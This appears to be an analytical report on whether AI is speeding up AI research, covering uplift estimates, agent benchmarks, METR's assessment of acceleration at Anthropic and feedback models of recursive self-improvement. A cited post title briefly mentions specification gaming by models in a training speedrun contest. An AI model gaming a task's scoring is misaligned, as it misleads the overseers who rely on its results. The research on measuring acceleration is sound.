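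OpenAI also reports a measure of activity in its research organisation, where AI agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person works. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full day to the count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's counts of code and experiments, although many OpenAI staff believe that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

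### From lines of code to faster progress

When AI speeds up coding, it speeds up AI progress by less, because researchers do more than write code, research also needs compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better ideas. Two analyses, by METR's Thomas Kwa and by Ryan Greenblatt, make it possible to estimate how much each factor reduces the gain.

In a July 2026 note, Kwa starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. He treats research as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

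Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is code, N is non-coding work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be a half, roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable, though he is quite unsure of it. If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies research output by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa finds that other values hardly change the answer, because the volume of code also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Producing eight times the code would then require each hour of coding to be about 23 times as productive, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace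 other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold gain per hour would be enough. The research gain is nearly threefold in both cases.

That stability is peculiar to gains of around eightfold. Applying Kwa's equations to the 45-fold figure for the third quarter gives very different results.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Research gain if code rises 8-fold | Research gain if code rises 45-fold |
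|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12 |

The top right-hand figure would also require AI to have made coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that lines of code are no longer comparable to those written in 2024, so the newer, larger number is less informative than the older one.

Kwa's result depends on assumptions about the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. AI could speed up routine code much more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7. Any help with non-coding work would raise the gain. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

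Greenblatt starts instead from Anthropic's poll, and asks in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what "four times more productive" could mean. It might mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast. It might mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Or it might mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though nobody would have chosen those tasks without it. Anthropic has published almost nothing about how it worded the question.

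Greenblatt then assumes that the first meaning is right and follows it through. He estimates that the speed of software research depends on how fast researchers work, S, and on experiment compute, E, as

S^0.55 · E^0.45

With the same chips, a fourfold S raises the speed of research about 2.15-fold. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. Overall progress therefore goes about 1.75 times as fast:

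2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Combining the two analyses gives an estimate of how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in code speeds up AI progress. Research output per person rises by a factor of 2.8, the speed of software research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, and overall progress by a factor of 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3, or about 1.5. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Starting point | Output per researcher | Speed of software research | Speed of AI progress |
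|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, if AI code is 1.83 times as long | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The same, if labour's exponent is one-third | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's poll, taken literally | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt's own guess | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The third row uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. Greenblatt considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a literal fourfold gain would speed up AI progress 1.3- to 2.1-fold. He guesses, with low confidence, that the gain for labour is 1.55-fold.

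All these rows describe the spring or early summer of 2026, and models have improved since. The rows also show why Anthropic could report a fourfold gain in output and still say that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace. Greenblatt disputes the same document's claim that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift the company observed. By his formula, the pace would double if researchers did everything 5.3 times as fast. He thinks a literal fortyfold gain would much more than double it, so Anthropic was either using a very different model or treating its poll as little more than a record of employees' impressions.

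### What agents do well

The conversion treats AI as a tool that makes people faster. Tests of agents on whole research tasks show more directly which parts of the work AI could take over.

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These numbers measure how much faster the code ran, not how much faster research progressed. A real training system that experts have already tuned also has less waste to remove.

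In another Anthropic test, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

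Public contests help show whether agents find new ideas or only adjust old ones. One contest is to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on the previous record mostly by adjusting settings, such as cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, but that Fable introduced changes of its own and set a new record.

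In a similar contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a starting point of 3,290 steps when the latest record claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234, closing 8 per cent of the gap and ranking eighteenth, while another agent closed 28 per cent. By September newer models were doing better on this kind of task. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check, mainly because of its strong result on a version of the same contest. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

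### Where agents still fail

Agents do worse when success is hard to define. Kinniment and colleagues' staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The group also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and the models did this less well than people, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take, where success may not be clear for months.

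A test published in July 2026 gave agents open-ended research problems and had them write up the results as papers. The authors who assessed the two papers firmly rejected both. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish and responded unimaginatively when they found a flaw in their design. They were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working, managed their resources poorly and drifted away from their instructions. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents failed at choosing and correcting a line of research, which tests with a fixed goal hardly measure.

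There is some evidence that this judgement is improving. Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude for 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the human's choice. It preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The increase is more informative than the level, because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The judge may also share the preferences of the models it assessed, since it comes from the same family.

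OpenAI's results suggest that AI's limits in research include engineering as well as judgement. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026) reports the company's November figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, so a system that can complete some tasks lasting days may still fail more than half of these shorter ones. Agents also completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

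Naam (2026) makes the sceptic's case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the same data and Google's. Benchmark scores, converted into a time horizon, suggest that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam estimates that the equivalent horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If these estimates are right, benchmark horizons are a very poor guide to how much work a research company can hand over to AI.

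The gap is this large partly because of the 80 per cent standard. Real requests can be vague or impossible to carry out, and if more than a fifth of them were impossible, no agent could meet the standard at any task length. OpenAI's agents succeed close to half the time on tasks of two to four hours, many times longer than 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is also converted from another scale, and is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its own measurements. Naam is right that real work is harder than benchmarks, but the factor of more than a hundred exaggerates the difference.

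Other comparisons also find that real work is harder. According to METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written software fixes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Someone has to check and repair work like this, and the time that takes reduces the uplift.

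Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research a great deal without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and that people could spend nearly all their time on it while Claude did the rest. If setting the direction took 5 per cent of a researcher's time and AI cut the time for everything else to zero, each researcher could do 20 times as much. But if choosing problems, checking results and rescuing failed attempts took a third of the time, each researcher could do at most three times as much, even if the agents worked instantly and cost nothing.

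## Has AI progress sped up?

Estimates of uplift depend on guesses about what researchers would have done without AI. The rate at which models improve provides a separate check. If AI now adds a great deal to AI research, new models should be improving faster than earlier ones did. A speed-up could have other causes, but without one, large claims about uplift would be hard to believe.

### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

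Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for a speed-up in four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly, so they judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, compared its predictions with the results of the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

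On the first three measures, there was strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

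WeirdML V2 may be the exception because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. So the speed-up may be real but limited to the kinds of work that developers train for. It is also possible that progress on WeirdML V2 sped up but went undetected, since the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

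Reasoning models arrived within months of heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer, and the test can't separate the effects of the three. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computing per answer rather than from more efficient software.

### A break or a continuing acceleration

In a break, progress shifts once from one steady pace to a faster one, so two straight lines with different slopes describe it. In a continuing acceleration, the pace keeps rising. A single discovery, such as a way to train models to reason, could cause a break, whereas feedback from AI to AI research should cause a continuing acceleration, because each better model would speed up work on the next.

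An index that is now gaining 16 points a year would look almost the same at first whether that pace stayed constant or doubled every year.

| Pace from now on | Gain after six months | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 points | 48 points |
| Doubles every year | 9.6 points | 162 points |

After six months the difference is 1.6 points, which noise in benchmark scores can easily hide. As a result, Epoch AI found that several curves that keep accelerating forecast individual measures about as well as the pair of lines did. The break best describes the data up to April 2026, but those data don't rule out continuing acceleration.

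Whatever its exact shape, the speed-up that came with reasoning models is poor evidence of feedback, because it began in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, so it doesn't mean that progress is slow.

### The time-horizon trend

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It revised the estimate in 2026, after adding tasks that take people longer and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (a doubling every 7.6 months). On these figures, horizons now double about 2.1 times as often, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's two- to threefold range. Anthropic also cites time horizons to support its statement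 that the rate of improvement is accelerating.

The essay predicts that the pace of AI progress will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' spending on compute. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of its training compute to 50 per cent. This is a fiftyfold increase, with no change in total compute. Reallocating the remaining compute could only double it again, and further growth would require a larger total.

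Time horizons may not show whether AI progress has sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, the longest would have passed 16 hours within seven weeks, and METR can't reliably measure horizons beyond that on its older tasks. Any slowdown or further acceleration since the spring would therefore fall in the range where the measurements are least reliable.

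### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's chart of AECI, its version of the capabilities index, shows a rise from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. The company's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, or 2.6 points every two months. Mythos Preview was therefore about four months ahead of the earlier trend, measured from Opus 4.6.

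How much this sped up the overall trend depends on where one puts the break. Anthropic calculated that with a break at Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure reflects one leap by one model, so it is a poor guide to future yearly progress.

Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its safety tests, described the gains the company could identify as "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It kept the details of the advance secret but gave outside reviewers more information. The explanation is plausible because the researchers were working with an earlier, weaker generation of models. But Anthropic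 had a stake in the answer, because its safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

A larger training run probably also contributed. Mythos belongs to a bigger class of model than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that it took about 10²⁷ operations to train, roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict for that date. But Anthropic's earlier models may have been below that trend, so a run that was ordinary for the industry could still have been a large step for the company.

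Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which fit the trend of the models before Mythos. If the company had found methods that improved every model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless its development was too far along to use them or it had much less compute. It also came too soon for Mythos to have helped much in building it. The evidence in April therefore favoured a jump limited to the new, larger class of model. Later models were needed to tell whether Anthropic as a whole was moving faster.

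### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined that question with access to Anthropic's internal data. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The fullest summary of METR's methods is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

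*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, via Scripps News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own comparison is with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
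| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the top row leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The range in the second row comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the resulting versions fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous in its overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

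METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, and it dated each model by the day most employees could use it. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that there was a single step at Mythos with no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

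A jump and a change of pace could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model, changed the factor to 1.69. These are rough fits to a few points, but they suggest that the Mythos jump accounts for part of METR's 1.9 and that the pace also increased somewhat.

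Models outside the Mythos class have lately gained almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. They can't keep gaining faster than the Mythos models for long without overtaking them. dprkay suspects that Opus has been catching up, partly because Anthropic can now train smaller models on the outputs of a larger one. If so, part of the recent pace is temporary.

### What caused the acceleration?

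METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Compute still contributes to progress at Anthropic, but its growth doesn't explain the acceleration.

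Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed to the speed-up, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

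The company had also polled its staff informally through emoji votes on Slack. On average, they reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR gave this little weight. By the formula Greenblatt applied to the fourfold figure from the earlier poll, researchers who did everything 12 times as fast would make overall progress about three times as fast, so the answers are somewhat higher than METR's central estimate would require.

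Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the calculation in the other direction. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If training compute grows as before, the whole acceleration has to come from software. Suppose compute used to supply a share c of progress. To double the total, software must speed up by a factor of

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

The speed-up in software progress is 2.5-fold if compute's share of progress was a third and threefold if it was a half. The speed-up in labour must be larger, roughly the square of the software figure if labour and experiment compute matter equally. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra estimates that labour sped up four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, and Cotra settles on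 about tenfold.

Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the staff's answer. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If AI caused only 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labour speed-up of 4.2, less than half of Cotra's figure.

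A further reason for caution is that doubling Anthropic's pace would imply very fast software progress. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a year of progress at the frontier was worth about 26 times more effective compute. If Anthropic's earlier pace was typical, twice that pace is worth 26 × 26, or about 680 times, in a year. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so software would have to account for the remaining gain of about 135-fold, or about 50-fold on the lowest version of the conversion. Both figures are far above Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for software progress as a whole. The conversion may not hold for models that rely so heavily on post-training. But a sceptic could reasonably conclude that AECI has risen faster than general ability because Anthropic trains for tasks like those in its benchmarks, and METR lists overfitting to benchmarks as a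 reason its estimate could be too high.

### Evidence that the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

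Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. In its favour, Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. METR also disclosed that one member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, METR never tried the unreleased models itself, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it is willing to criticise redactions. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but the 80 per cent attributed to AI rests mostly on evidence that is still secret.

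Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, so small differences in these numbers matter. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

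METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic says in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has. AECI estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so they are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

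### Did Anthropic speed up late?

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that does not depend on AI having helped. The frontier's slope on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in 2024, but that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. Each company sped up once and became the frontier as it did so, so the two doublings do not mean that the frontier is moving four times as fast as before. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

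This fits one of METR's odder results, that an index including all developers shows a smaller increase after October 2025 (1.4 instead of 1.9). If OpenAI sped up in 2024, most of METR's comparison period already includes OpenAI's faster pace, which would make the increase smaller. METR suggested two other explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

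Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, so nostalgebraist's explanation has to rely on the amount or quality of the later training. METR's finding about compute rules out the version in which Anthropic's total training compute began to grow faster. It doesn't obviously rule out better reinforcement learning, or a shift of compute towards it from other kinds of training. METR saw separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning that could probably settle the matter, but they aren't public.

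Both explanations can be partly true. A late gain from reinforcement learning would fit METR's view that something other than AI helped start the acceleration in 2025. AI could then have become the main cause during 2026, when staff were using much stronger models. But the rival explanation does undermine the inference from timing alone. OpenAI's pace had already doubled without capable coding agents, a year before the doubling that coincided with their arrival.

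### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI agents now control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google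 DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. In the Jones model, steady progress requires growing research effort. AI may now supply part of that growth at Google and be a major factor in its gains, even as the index keeps rising in a straight line. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how fast the index would have risen without it, because the chart doesn't show a slowdown that AI prevented.

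The pace may also have changed between the two statements. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, the later ones after the October report. But frequent releases are weak evidence of faster improvement, because a company can divide the same gain among more models. For this reason, Epoch AI ran one version of its acceleration test with the scores between releases filled in.

Differences in measurement could account for some of the gap between the two companies. Each uses its own index, and the same progress may form a straight line on one and a curve on the other. The starting date also matters. Google's progress would look steady if its gain from reasoning models came before the period it examined, while Anthropic's would appear to speed up if its gain came during its own period. METR warned that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later increase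 look larger than it is.

Part of the difference is probably real. METR found that even at Anthropic, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and AI writes most of the code at both companies. If automated coding were enough to double the pace of progress, Google should have noticed. So Anthropic's acceleration, if METR has measured it correctly, must come partly from something else. Anthropic may use agents for more of the research itself, or it may have hired well or found a better training method that Google lacked or already had.

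New models should help to distinguish these possibilities. If Anthropic was catching up with an improvement others made earlier, its scores should keep rising at about 29 AECI points a year or fall back towards the old rate. If its models are doing a growing share of the research, its rate should increase again, and Google's scores should start to rise faster as its own agents take over more of the work.

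## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic once and never do it again. Suppose a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their research effort, then adds no more people, chips or better tools. In the Jones model with λ and β both equal to 1, software efficiency at first improves twice as fast. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so by the time efficiency has doubled, its growth rate has fallen to its original level.

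Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or physical compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee either. If AI replaced every researcher at the same cost, progress would at first continue at the same pace.

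### Three links in a loop

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links. Better software makes AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better software. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is their product:

strength = r × ε_RC × ε_CA

Here ε_CA is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and ε_RC is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. The last link is r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own if the feedback strength is above 1.

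They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for capability, defining C as e^ECI. Across past models, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added roughly 6.5 index points, and they assume that better software helps as much as more compute, so ε_CA is 6.5. For r they take the round figure of 1, because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. The condition then becomes

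ε_RC > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5, points, which at this threshold exactly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

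Nobody has measured that. Cunningham and colleagues start instead from the poll in which Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain, and treat it as an overestimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087, or about 0.56. At that strength, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a factor of only 1.5. The match between uplift and points is loose, since the employees were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

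### Inputs that could reverse the answer

The table changes the inputs and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Software efficiency improves sixfold a year, not threefold | 0.92 |
| Software efficiency improves tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| All of the fourfold uplift came in the last eight points | 1.1 |
| Uplift is 2.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Labour supplies a third of research effort | 0.19 |
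| Uplift is 2.5-fold and labour supplies a third | 0.12 |

Anson Ho's best guess for software progress as a whole is tenfold, which is enough to carry the loop past the threshold. The timing of the uplift is also enough. An average over 16 points doesn't show when the gains arrived, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each point has lately been worth more than the one before. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, the return had already reached 15 per cent by the end of the period.

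The downward corrections are larger. Kwa (2026) put the uplift at Anthropic at about 2.5 rather than 4. More importantly, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also takes compute. With Ho and Whitfill's one-third weight on labour, the strength of the feedback falls to 0.19, and even tenfold software progress raises it only to 0.39. Two other inputs may also make the estimate too high. The figure for growth in effort leaves out inference for research, which grew enormously at OpenAI this year, and counting it would lower r. If some software gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better software on a fixed stock of chips adds less than 6.5 points.

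So the loop is probably below the threshold, but the calculation omits a second loop that could make up some of the difference. Better software also makes models cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could push the total above 1 even when the main loop falls short. The evidence they cite suggests that the second loop is weak at present. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, each 1 per cent of speed-up from human contributors cost about $2,500. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

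A loop that passed the threshold could also fall back below it. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's compute to zero, training would still use half as much compute as before. The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but AI might do this without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Bostrom's takeoff is about general ability, so a narrow loop wouldn't be enough unless the narrow systems discovered something of broader use, such as a way for models to learn from far less data.

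### Two conditions in place of one

Tadepalli divides AI's contribution differently, into the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If L is the number of human researchers, X is the number of researchers that AI on the company's chips is equivalent to, and α is the share of tasks AI can do, total research effort R obeys two limits:

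R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61.

A company with 1,000 researchers might have enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 1,000. If the AI learned to do 99 per cent of the tasks but got no cheaper to run, the company would still have at most 2,000 researchers' worth of effort, because the same chips would be spread over more tasks. If the AI could still do only half the tasks but became free to run, people could concentrate on the other half, but by the second formula total effort would never exceed 5.9 times what they could do alone. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't improve come to limit total effort.

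Efficiency returns are easier to calculate. They are the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, both in continuous yearly rates:

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

This is r applied to the cost of running AI, and the threshold is again 1. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science exam.

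For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. If a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, the share of research it can do depends on how much working time goes into tasks of each length. In METR's data the longest tasks thin out in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. The formula for capability returns is

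r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

where k = 1.31 describes how the long tasks thin out, s = 0.46 is software's share, g_h = 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon, and g_R = 0.86 is that of staff. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

The estimate of k depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours, but even with the lowest k that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, capability returns are still about 1.4. AI's horizon for real work is shorter than its horizon on benchmarks, but this matters little because only the growth rate enters the formula. It would matter more if the horizon for real work were also growing more slowly.

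Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

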